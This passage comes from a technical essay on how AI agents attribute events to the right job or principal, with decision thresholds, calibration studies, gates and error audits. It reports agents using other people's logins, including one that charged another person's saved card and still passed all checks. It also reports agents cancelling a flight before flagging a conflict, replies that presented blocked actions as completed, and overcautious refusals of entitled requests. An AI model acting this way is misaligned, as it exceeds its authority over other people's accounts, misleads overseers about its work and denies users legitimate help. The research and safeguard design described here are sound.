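The other 320 turns were ambiguous, such as "What time does that place close?" On 200 of them the speaker faced the intended listener, and on 120 the speaker faced the other party. These are the results when the models also had the speaker's profile:

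| Model | Speaker faces the listener: without direction | With direction | Speaker faces the other party: without direction | With direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 56.0% | 99.5% | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 70.0% | 96.5% | 62.5% | 11.7% |

The models almost always followed the direction the speaker faced, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers warn that agents should treat it as only one clue, but the wording of the ambiguous turns gave the models little else to use. Human judges who read 35 of these turns without the direction were right 54.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The speaker faced the intended listener on 62.5% of the ambiguous turns, so following the direction was reasonable, and it raised Qwen3.6's overall accuracy on them from about 56% to 66%.

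Warnings did little to help. The researchers told Qwen3.6 that people sometimes look away from the person they are addressing, and that it should rely on the conversation if the clues conflicted. It still followed the direction the speaker was looking on 81.7% of the misleading turns, and its accuracy on the other ambiguous turns fell from 99.5% to 91.5%. An agent should probably ask whether it is being addressed when the clues conflict, but the test allowed only a response or silence.

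The same experiment shows that an agent can keep people's details apart and still reveal them to the wrong person. On some turns, one person asked the agent about the other. When Qwen3.6 had only the questioner's profile, it described the questioner instead in 29.8% of its answers. When it had both profiles, that fell to 6.5%, but the share of answers that revealed something the other person had not mentioned in the conversation rose from 3.3% to 45.3%.

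A rule to use only what people had said aloud roughly halved these disclosures on the questions that invited them. A stricter rule that each profile was confidential reduced them from 47.5% to 8.8%, but it also made the model refuse many questions it could have answered from the conversation.

### Counting actions in the wrong account

Few of these tests count how often an agent attaches an event to the wrong task or principal. Muses-Bench records whether a meeting suited everyone, and MURMUR records whether a task succeeded, but an agent can fail at either for reasons unrelated to attribution. The messages also arrive with correct names and usually concern a handful of tasks, so the tests don't include cases like an unsigned email that could belong to any of three invoices.

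Most of the people in these tests are simulated too, and the simulation affects the scores. When Yang and colleagues had a weaker model play the participants in Muses-Bench's meetings, the same agents' success rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, come closer to a direct count. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which 99 people have accounts, and recorded whose account the agent was using at every step. The agents shared a memory of 763 past logins. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the five notes retrieved from memory included somebody else's login.

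The agents rarely used the wrong login when it reached them. DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in 0 of 60 runs with ordinary notes, and in 3 of 60 when the notes described the logins as facts about the current user. A test that counted only how often the wrong login reached the model would have greatly overstated the danger.

The researchers then made the situation harder. They removed the user's own login for one app and put another person's working login in its place, and they varied only how the memory described it. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model acted in the other person's account:

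| Model | Record without an owner | Record with the owner's name at the end | Note without an owner | Note that begins by naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

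Across this set of tasks and an earlier one, naming the owner in an otherwise identical note reduced the number of runs in which the agent used the wrong account from 92 to 1 out of 305. The format of a name made little difference in Muses-Bench, but here moving the name from the end of a record to the start reduced Claude Sonnet 5's wrong-account runs from 28 to 3, although the punctuation also changed. A general instruction to use only the current user's logins was much less effective, and Claude still used the wrong login in 25 of 35 runs.

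The models did much better when the memory also contained the user's own login. DeepSeek's count for the record without an owner fell from 31 to 1, and Claude's fell from 31 to 0. The models could pick the right login from two, but when the memory held only a wrong one, they usually accepted it instead of looking up the right one. The same difficulty arises in record matching when an email belongs to none of the open jobs.

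Labeling a saved login with its owner's name helps only if the name is correct. When the researchers put the current user's name on another person's login, DeepSeek used the login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude used it in 19, even in the note format that had almost eliminated the problem. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend that the software take the owner's name from the authenticated session in which it saved the login, and keep each user's memory separate.

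The agents seldom checked whose account they had entered. In the earlier set of tasks, after logging in as somebody else, DeepSeek looked at the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs and Claude in 5 of 116. AppWorld's own tests also missed some of the errors, passing 29 runs in which the agent had used another person's account. In one of these, DeepSeek bought the earbuds the user had asked for, charged them to the other person's saved card, and passed all nine checks.

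## How confident an agent should be before it acts

The architects' assistant can rarely be certain that an email belongs to the job it has picked, so it needs a rule for when to act and when to ask Lund. The rule depends on how much trouble it is to ask her and how much harm would come from acting on the wrong job.

Call the cost of asking *a*, the cost of acting on a wrong link *L*, and the linkage confidence *p*. If the assistant acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, it pays *a* and then does the right thing. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × L < a, or:

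p > 1 − a/L

Suppose asking Lund a question carries a penalty of 1 unit, roughly a minute of her time. Filing an internal note under the wrong job carries a penalty of 4, because somebody has to notice the mistake and move the note. Sending a wrong invoice carries a penalty of 200, which covers the correction, the apology and the harm if one client sees another's prices. The assistant then needs a confidence of 0.75 to file a note (1 − 1/4) and 0.995 to send an invoice (1 − 1/200).

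In the record linkage example, the hotel job had a probability of 0.999 when the email quoted the invoice number, 0.83 when it didn't, and 0.45 when the hotel had two jobs open. We assume for now that Lund has approved the amounts, so the only doubt is which invoice the sender wants.

| Email | Confidence | Expected cost of filing a note | Expected cost of sending the invoice | What the assistant does |
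|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the invoice number | 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.2 | Files the note and sends the invoice |
| No number, one hotel job | 0.83 | 0.68 | 34 | Files the note but asks before sending |
| No number, two hotel jobs | 0.45 | 2.2 | 110 | Asks before doing either |

The second email shows why each action needs its own threshold for "belongs to this task". With a single threshold of 0.75, the assistant would send the invoice, and about one in six such invoices would be wrong. With a single threshold of 0.995, it would interrupt Lund over a note that it could easily move later. The harness should therefore store the probability, not a yes or no, so that a gate (a rule that allows, holds or refuses an action) can compare it with the threshold for that action.

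### The reject option

The same rule has a long history in pattern recognition, where declining to classify a case is called the reject option. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for trading errors against rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the system answers only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. Dividing the assistant's losses by L gives c = a/L, so the two rules are the same.

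The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An operator can therefore concentrate on making the estimates accurate near the thresholds the agent uses.

Most later research uses one rejection cost for every case, although the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that the cost may vary in practice. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost for each case. This version suits an agent because the cost of asking relative to the cost of an error changes with every action.

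Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject. In ambiguity rejection, several answers fit about equally well, as with the two hotel jobs. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything the system has seen, as an email about new work might be. The assistant should ask Lund a different question in each case. Asking "Which of the hotel's two jobs?" resolves an ambiguity, but it could lead her to a wrong answer if the email is about something new. The options should therefore include "neither".

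Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. Hendrickx and colleagues advise against using it on estimated scores and prefer to set the threshold from error rates measured at different cut-offs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. The practice could require a higher score for clients with several open jobs if reviewed emails showed that the assistant was overconfident about those clients.

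### When doing nothing is the mistake

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an email assistant that had to decide when to help its user schedule a meeting. Horvitz compares the expected benefits and drawbacks of each option, including doing nothing, which has a drawback if the email needed action.

Let M be the loss from ignoring an email that belongs to a job and needs action. Ignoring an email has an expected loss of p × M, so it is better than asking only when p is below a/M. This gives the assistant a lower threshold as well as an upper one. These losses are one way to set the error limits in Fellegi and Sunter's rule.

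Suppose the assistant receives a message from an unfamiliar address that reads, "Stop, the figure is wrong." If ignoring a real warning is 200 times as harmful as pausing a job needlessly, the assistant should ignore the message for a given job only when the probability that it concerns that job is below 0.005. In the earlier example, the probability that an email from an unfamiliar address belonged to any particular one of the three jobs with an invoice waiting was just under 0.03. That is far too low to justify sending anything, but high enough to justify holding all three invoices for an hour while the assistant asks Lund.

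### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule assumes that Lund answers at once. If a delay costs w, asking costs a + w and the threshold falls to 1 − (a + w)/L. Delaying an invoice that has to go out before the client's payment run might cost 3, which would lower the threshold from 0.995 to 0.98.

Some questions also lose their value while the agent keeps working. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from 84 tasks and gave it back to the agents at different points, in more than 6,000 runs. On one set of short tool-use tasks, they measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

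| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an agent that learned its goal late did no better than one that never learned it. A very late answer about an input may even have done harm. Knowing which job an email belongs to is more like knowing the goal than knowing an input, because everything the assistant does next depends on it. If the assistant is going to ask, it should therefore do so before acting on a guess.

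Lund can also answer wrongly. If she does so with probability e, asking costs a + e × L, and the assistant should act without asking when p > 1 − e − a/L. If she picks the wrong job once in 100 answers, the threshold for an invoice falls from 0.995 to 0.985. In the worst case, she approves whatever the assistant proposes, so her answer is wrong as often as the assistant's guess, and asking takes her time without preventing any mistakes.

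Even looking for evidence can be harmful. If the assistant reads both files to decide between the hotel and the school, both clients' prices enter its context. It should start with evidence that discloses little, such as headers and invoice numbers. If that isn't enough, a separate process can read the files and return only a job number. Questions can disclose information too. Asking Lund "Do you mean the hotel's invoice or the school's?" tells an outside sender who the other clients are, so it is safer to ask for the invoice number.

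Finally, an early mistake can make later ones more likely. If the assistant files a note under the wrong job, the note joins that job's history and may count as evidence when the next email arrives. Suppose a misfiled note has a 5% chance of leading to a wrong invoice. The expected loss from misfiling it is then 4 + 0.05 × 200 = 14, so the threshold for filing it rises to 0.93 and a confidence of 0.83 is no longer enough. The practice can avoid most of this loss by marking the note as provisional and not letting the assistant use it as evidence for later links.

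### Keeping two candidates open

The assistant doesn't have to choose between the hotel's two jobs as soon as the email arrives. Ha (1997) studied class-selective rejection, in which a system rules out only the least likely answers and keeps the rest. Keeping more answers lowers the risk of discarding the right one, but leaves more to sort out later. If the assistant kept only one job, it would keep the right answer 45% of the time, compared with 91% if it kept both jobs and about 99.5% if it also kept "new work".

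The harness can store the email once, with a link to each candidate and its probability, and the assistant can do whatever would be useful whichever candidate is correct. For example, it can thank the sender without naming a job and check that both invoices are ready to send. Reading both files is fairly safe because both jobs belong to the same client. If the candidates were the hotel and the school, the assistant should keep the two files in separate contexts.

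A mistake also costs less when both jobs are for the same client. Sending the hotel the wrong one of its own invoices might cost 20 instead of 200, because no other client's prices get out. The assistant can calculate the expected cost by multiplying each possible mistake's probability by its cost and adding the results. With a 0.45 chance that the email concerns the other hotel job and a 0.09 chance that it is about new work, sending an invoice has an expected cost of about 0.45 × 20 + 0.09 × 200 = 27. That is much less than the 110 in the simple calculation, but still far more than the cost of asking a question.

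New evidence can then change the probabilities. Suppose the sender writes again and mentions the kitchen. That mention is nine times as likely if the email is about the hotel's kitchen job as if it is about any of the alternatives, so the probability that it is about the kitchen job rises from 0.45 to 0.88. The assistant can now file a note under that job, but it should still ask before sending the invoice.

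An agent should also recalculate its confidence just before any step it can't undo, because an approval or correction may have arrived since it last checked. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) found that agents often skip this kind of check. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output. The harness should therefore run the recheck so that the model doesn't have to remember to do it.

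### Should authority ever be a matter of probability?

The example so far assumes that Lund has approved the amounts. If the email itself is supposed to be her approval, the assistant has to be right about both the job and the sender. If it is 99.9% sure of the job and 99% sure that Lund wrote the email, and the two are independent, it is about 98.9% sure of both, which is below the threshold for an invoice.

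Some people would object to the calculation itself and require verified identity for any consequential action, however high the score. They would argue that an email Lund probably wrote is not the same as the approval her rule requires, and that she is the one who answers to the client afterwards. *AgentAbstain* describes a similar proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, in which a checkpoint blocks any tool call the agent lacks the authority to make. The agent must then ask for clarification, carry out a limited verification or hand the case to someone else.

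A more technical objection is that a score trained on honest mistakes doesn't measure the risk that someone has faked the evidence. The email with the invoice number scored 0.999 because all three fields matched, but an impostor can make them match on purpose.

Suppose one email in 10,000 comes from someone posing as the hotel to get its invoice, with a forged address, the right number and good timing. Unrelated emails match on all three fields only 0.005% of the time, so the impostor's likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.00005 = 20,000. Multiplied by the prior of 0.0001, that gives 2, and the hotel's probability becomes:

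151.2 / (151.2 + 0.2 + 0.011 + 2) = 0.986

That level of confidence is too low for sending an invoice. Checking more fields of the same kind doesn't help, because the impostor will match every one he can copy, while the hotel's real staff will sometimes fail to match them. He can also keep trying until an email gets through. A filter for unusual messages won't reliably catch him, because a good imitation looks ordinary. Only evidence he can't copy will reliably expose him, such as a login to Lund's account or her answer through a channel the assistant already trusts.

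The case for using probabilities is that verified identity is often missing, and refusing to act also harms people. Lund might be on a building site with only her private email, while a small contractor waits for a payment she has in fact approved. GPT-5.6-Sol's caution with documents in Muses-Bench had a similar downside for people entitled to them. Verification can also be wrong, since someone else might be using Lund's account.

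The first view is stronger for actions such as sending an invoice, mainly because the assistant can usually get verification by asking Lund to approve the invoice through her usual account. The second view is stronger for actions that are easy to undo or that only prevent harm. Nobody should have to log in to make the assistant pause an invoice. When Lund can't be reached, the practice can rely on a rule she set beforehand, such as letting her bookkeeper release invoices below a certain amount. The assistant still has to verify the bookkeeper, but it doesn't have to guess what Lund would want.

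### How far to trust a model's stated confidence

An agent needs a probability to apply any of these thresholds, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is. Tests from 2026 suggest that the model's answer is usually too high.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen correct solution would get a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.50.

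| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column shows the more serious problem. Correcting GPT's estimates against past results reduced their average error from 0.42 to 0.01, but this kind of correction doesn't change their order. An agent that estimates a 35% chance of success for every task is perfectly calibrated if it succeeds 35% of the time, but its estimates can't be used to decide which tasks to check.

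Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the average error to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Asking several models didn't solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Smaller models tend to overestimate their chance of success more. In *Blind Spots* (2026), before starting command-line tasks, models estimated their chance of completing them. On the easier of two test sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. Training can help somewhat. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating a confidence that matched its results. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same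 task would fail.

An agent's score can also be low either because the work is hard or because the request is unclear, and asking the user is likely to help only in the second case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report the two kinds of doubt separately. This made them better at asking about unclear requests, but no single threshold for asking was best. In simulated household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced the share of unclear requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 62% to 4%. At the higher threshold, DeepSeek-v3.2 still asked about 98% of them, with fewer unnecessary questions. An operator who changes models should therefore set the thresholds again.

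Most of these tests measure confidence in completing a whole task, which is harder to judge than whether an email belongs to a job, so the errors may differ in size for email matching. The test results are still another reason to rely on reviewed emails rather than the model's stated confidence.

The probability doesn't have to come from a language model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small model to decide when a desktop assistant should offer help. It connects each event with the files, applications and web pages involved, so it can detect when the same file comes up again. It ranked events that needed help above others 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the best language model they tested in this role, and took 11 milliseconds per event instead of 40.

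Its average calibration error was 0.334, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for the language models. Simple logistic regression had a lower error, 0.201, but was no better than guessing at recognising the events where the assistant should stay silent. A gate needs good ranking as well as good calibration, because a model can be well calibrated and still rank events poorly.

The small model uses a threshold of 0.5 for every event. When the only alternative is silence, that is the right threshold if an unwanted suggestion is as bad as a missed opportunity to help. That assumption may be reasonable for suggestions, which the user can ignore, but not for sending invoices. Most of the system's benefit came from parts other than the trigger. Across 14 language models, the full system raised the score for useful suggestions by an average of 16.7 points. Removing the trigger, so that the assistant made a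 suggestion at every event, lowered the score by only 3.2 points, while replacing the files and pages the system selected with random ones lowered it by 8.6.

### Whether agents ask when they should

An agent could have poor estimates and still ask at the right moments. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements, which the agent could discover only by starting work. It could then ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps.

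Given all the information, four models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts, but they solved only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in the information and Claude Opus 4.6 about 61%. Only 54% of each model's questions were relevant. Trinh and colleagues count irrelevant questions because otherwise an agent could get a good score by asking about everything. They also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, which helped it solve more tasks, so the skill is at least partly learnable.

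Some models ask questions much more often than others. Gulati and colleagues ran each model through 100 sessions with unclear office tasks and found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question from GPT and Claude came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively, which was probably too late for an answer about the goal to help much.

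A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains an agent to ask questions that reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal. This is a useful start, but if the assistant is already 99.9% sure that an event belongs to the hotel job, asking would reduce its uncertainty without changing its decision.

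Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents can tell which hidden facts matter to a decision. Their 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, included hidden facts that would change the best plan and similarly worded ones that wouldn't. Four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. These results are from November 2026, so the problem is not confined to older models.

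Agents also don't seem to become more careful when a mistake would do more harm. *AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and a nearly identical one in which it should refuse or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. When the models should have refused or asked, they did so 63% of the time if the task would change something, such as by sending an email, and 62% of the time if it would only produce a report. A model left to itself may therefore use about the same confidence threshold for a note and an invoice. The practice should set its gate to require more confidence when a mistake would do more harm.

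### Showing, telling or enforcing

Besides comparing a probability with a threshold, a gate can require the agent's actions to be consistent with the recorded state of the task, such as which invoices Lund has approved and which have already gone out. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) measured how strictly a gate should enforce this.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of giving an agent the task's state, using the Qwen3-235B model. In their tests, a user guides the agent through a purchasing project in 44 messages. The agent has to carry out each step once, refuse blocked or cancelled steps, and not repeat a finished step just because the user mentions it. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes. The first two columns of results are for projects with ten steps. The last two are for a separate set of 64 episodes,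 before and after another model reworded the user's requests.

| What the agent gets | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 41% | 50% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 62% | 61% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 92% | 58% |
| The same instruction, plus a gate that blocks violations | 98% | 95% | 100% | 78% |

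Showing the model an accurate record often did not prevent mistakes. In one episode, the checklist marked an insurance certificate as obtained, and the agent noted this but ordered the certificate again. The gate prevented such mistakes even when the model ignored the instruction.

The last column shows the gate's weakness. The software has to match each request to a step before it can apply the right rule. After the rewording, it still matched about 97.7% of requests correctly, but that leaves about one wrong match per 44-message episode. If it matches a request to a step that is already finished, it reports with complete confidence that there is nothing to do, so the agent never carries out the step the user wanted. The agents with only a conversation or a checklist avoided this problem because they matched the requests themselves.

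On a test of airline customer service, a gate that enforced the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. On another test, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when it was time to act, and a gate that enforced the software's judgement lowered a smaller model's score from 63% to 55%. In a typical run, this gate blocked about 22 of the agent's choices, 17 of which were right.

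This suggests that the gate at Lund's practice should block actions based on recorded facts but not on guesses. Code can look up whether Lund has approved invoice 2291, so the gate should block the invoice if she hasn't. It takes judgement to decide whether "go ahead" refers to that invoice, so there the gate should apply the threshold and ask if the score is too low. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a gate show which step it has matched to the request, and ask the user when it can't find a match. It should also tell the agent at once when it blocks something. Without that notice, one model's replies presented 70 of 86 blocked actions as completed.

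### How much review a threshold requires

A threshold is only useful if someone can answer the questions it produces. Consider a larger firm whose agents handle 10,000 events a day, each of which could lead to an invoice. A wrong invoice again costs 200 and a review costs 1. Suppose the scores are well calibrated and fall into these illustrative bands:

| Linkage confidence | Events a day | Average confidence | Wrong links a day |
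|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.999 | 8,000 | 0.9998 | 1.6 |
| 0.995 to 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 3 |
| 0.98 to 0.995 | 500 | 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 300 | 0.95 | 15 |
| Below 0.90 | 200 | 0.60 | 80 |

The cost rule gives a threshold of 0.995, which sends 1,000 events a day to review. If each reviewer makes 30 decisions an hour for six hours a day, or 180 a day, the firm needs six reviewers.

If it has only three, they can review 540 events a day. The firm can then use a threshold of 0.98, which sends 500 to review. Hendrickx and colleagues describe methods that look for the best performance under such a limit on how many cases the system may reject. At the lower threshold, five more wrong invoices go out each day, at a cost of 1,000. The firm saves only 500 in reviews, so it would do better to hire more people. Acting on an event at the new threshold has an expected cost of (1 − 0.98) × 200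 = 4, so the shortage of reviewers has made the firm act as if each review cost 4 instead of 1.

With one reviewer, the firm couldn't even check all the events below 0.90. It should then hold the events it can't check or let the agents send fewer kinds of document. If it released the events between 0.90 and 0.98 without review, the average loss would be 10 per event.

When agents take several kinds of action, reviewers should start with the action that has the highest expected loss, rather than the one with the lowest confidence. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L, where p is the agent's confidence and L is the loss if the agent is wrong. A note with a confidence of 0.60 and a loss of 4 has an expected loss of 1.6, while an invoice with a confidence of 0.98 and a loss of 200 has an expected loss of 4, so reviewers should check the invoice first.

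The firm should also measure how fast its reviewers work before it sets the threshold. Three reviewers working at the speed of the slowest matcher in the census rehearsal could check about 320 events a day, and at the speed of the fastest, about 970. At the faster speed they could almost keep up with a threshold of 0.995, but at the slower speed they could not keep up with even 0.98.

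## Measuring how often events are attached wrongly

The staffing figures for the larger firm were based on the assumption that links with a confidence of 0.997 are right 99.7% of the time. The firm can test this assumption only by counting wrong attachments, and the error rate depends heavily on what the firm divides that count by.

### What to divide by

Suppose Lund's assistant handles ten events in a morning, concerning four jobs:

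| Event | Belongs to | Attached to | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hotel asks about the opening date | Hotel | Hotel | 1 |
| 2. Supplier quotes for the hotel's windows | Hotel | Hotel | 0 |
| 3. School returns its signed contract | School | School | 0 |
| 4. Couple ask for the latest plan | House | House | 1 |
| 5. Lund approves the hotel's invoice | Hotel | School | 2 |
| 6. Magazine sends a newsletter | No job | No job | 0 |
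| 7. School asks whether its contract arrived | School | No job | 0 |
| 8. Student applies for a post | No job | No job | 0 |
| 9. Lund moves two site visits | Hotel and house | Hotel and house | 2 |
| 10. Bookkeeper says to order a survey | Clinic | Clinic, as Lund's instruction | 1 |

Event 5 is a false match for the school and a missed match for the hotel. The assistant sends the school's invoice and sets a payment reminder for it, so one wrong attachment leads to two wrong actions. Event 7 is a missed match. The assistant attaches event 10 to the right job but mistakes the bookkeeper for Lund.

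| Divided by | False match | Missed match | Wrong principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 events | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 8 attachments | 12.5% | not counted | 12.5% |
| 7 actions | 29% | not counted | 14% |
| 4 workstreams | 25% | 50% | 25% |

If the practice lumped all the errors together, it could report that the assistant got 30% of events, 25% of attachments, 43% of actions or 75% of jobs wrong. The rate per action most closely reflects the harm done. The rate per attachment helps set thresholds, but an assistant can lower it by leaving every difficult email unattached, so the practice should also report missed matches.

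Errors about the principal need their own count because they have a different remedy. The assistant may wrongly accept the bookkeeper as Lund, or wrongly refuse Lund because it doesn't recognise her. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes wrongful refusals of legitimate tasks among nine things a benchmark of agents' authority should measure. Newsletters and status notices contain no instructions, so a practice that receives many of them should also divide its errors about the principal by the number of instructions.

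These measurements all require a log that records which principal each task was for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes organisations whose agents serve several principals but whose records lack this information. The log also needs separate fields for who sent a message and whom it concerns. *SpeakerMem-R1* warns that memory systems can merge the two.

Measuring accuracy over every possible pair of event and job makes almost any system look good. Ten events and four jobs form 40 pairs, and the assistant classifies 37 of them correctly, or 92.5%. If the practice counts all 40 of its open jobs instead of four, there are 400 pairs, and the same three mistakes give a score of 99.25%. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021), in *Quality assessment in data linkage*, therefore prefer precision (here 7 of 8 links are correct) and recall (7 of 9 true matches are found). They also advise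 against using F1 to compare linkage methods, because it depends on how many links each method makes.

Real data show the same divergence on a smaller scale. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, tested a method for linking babies' hospital records to their mothers' on 72,817 babies whose mothers they knew. The method made 72,520 links, of which 636, or 0.9%, were false. It left another 297 babies unlinked, so 933 babies, or 1.3%, were not linked to the right mother.

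The errors were also unevenly spread. By Harron and colleagues' counts, the method failed for about 7.4% of twins and other multiple births and 1.1% of single babies. An overall rate of 1.3% would understate the risk of error for someone studying twins, or for a client with two jobs at the same practice.

### Why a clean sample proves little

The simplest audit is to have a person check a random sample of attachments. If the true error rate is p, the chance that all n sampled attachments are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who finds no errors in n cases can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. With 300 cases, that limit is 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or 100 hours of checking at 30 cases an hour.

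Even a good system will often fail this test. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the target, a sample of 3,000 has a 78% chance of containing at least one error. With one error, the auditor would need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. The larger firm's most confident links were supposed to be wrong 0.02% of the time. Checking that would take 15,000 cases without an error, nearly two days' worth of those links.

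### A stratified audit

An auditor can learn more from the same amount of work by sampling uncertain links more heavily. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Statistics Canada typically groups pairs of records by linkage weight before sampling them for review.

Suppose the firm audits 10,000 attachments, of which 9,500 have high linkage confidence and 500 are near the threshold:

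| Group | Attachments | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 9,500 | 500 | 1 | 19 | 1 to 105 |
| Near the threshold | 500 | 100 | 12 | 60 | 32 to 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 13 | 79 | about 45 to 175 |

One error in 500, or 0.2%, implies 19 errors among 9,500 attachments. Twelve in 100, or 12%, implies 60 among the other 500. The total is 79 errors in 10,000 attachments, or about 0.8%. The auditor must weight the groups by size because she deliberately checked a larger share of the doubtful links. If she divided the 13 errors she found by the 600 links she checked, she would report 2.2%.

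The ranges for the two groups are exact binomial limits. To combine them, she takes the distance from each estimate to its upper limit, which is 86 for the first group and 40 for the second. The square root of 86² + 40² is about 95, so the upper limit for the total is about 175. The same calculation with the lower limits gives about 45, so the error rate is probably between 0.45% and 1.75%.

The high-confidence group accounts for only a quarter of the estimated errors but most of the uncertainty about how many more there could be. Each error found in its sample represents 19 in the whole group. If the auditor had found no errors in that sample, her estimated total would have been 60, and with two it would have been 98. Checking the remaining 400 links near the threshold would probably turn up another 48 mistakes to correct. But if that group's total came out at 60 as expected, the upper limit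 on all errors would fall only from about 175 to 165.

The gain over a plain audit is moderate. A plain random sample of 600 would probably have contained about five errors, giving a range of roughly 27 to 194. The larger benefit is that the firm now has a separate error rate for links near its threshold, where it has to decide what to send to review.

### When the auditor is wrong

The auditor's mistakes matter most where real errors are rare. If she wrongly rejects 0.5% of correct attachments, she will report two or three false errors among the 500 high-confidence cases, on top of the one real error. Scaled up, the false errors add about 47 to the estimate. A rate of 0.5% may be optimistic, since reviewers in the Indiana health records project disagreed on at least 1.8% of pairs.

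Two reviewers should judge the sampled cases without seeing the agent's choice or each other's verdicts. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) had staff check how PatentsView, a public database of US patents, had grouped patents by inventor. The staff started from the database's groups, removed patents that seemed wrong and searched for missing ones. If they found no mistake, they treated the group as correct. The researchers warn that this probably made the system look slightly better than it was.

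Some cases will remain impossible to judge. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 extracted facts from documents, and 12.6% of them could not be compared with the reference data. Its precision on the rest was 0.528. Across all the extracted facts, precision would be 0.461 if every uncheckable fact was wrong and 0.588 if every one was right. Reporting both limits is more honest than dropping the undecided cases, which are probably harder than average.

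The cases with known answers may also be unrepresentative. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) had reference labels for only 15% of the records in its South African HIV data, and corrected its estimates because those records differed from the others. The architects would have a similar problem if they tested the assistant only on emails that quote an invoice number, since these are easy for both the auditor and the assistant.

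### Finding missed matches

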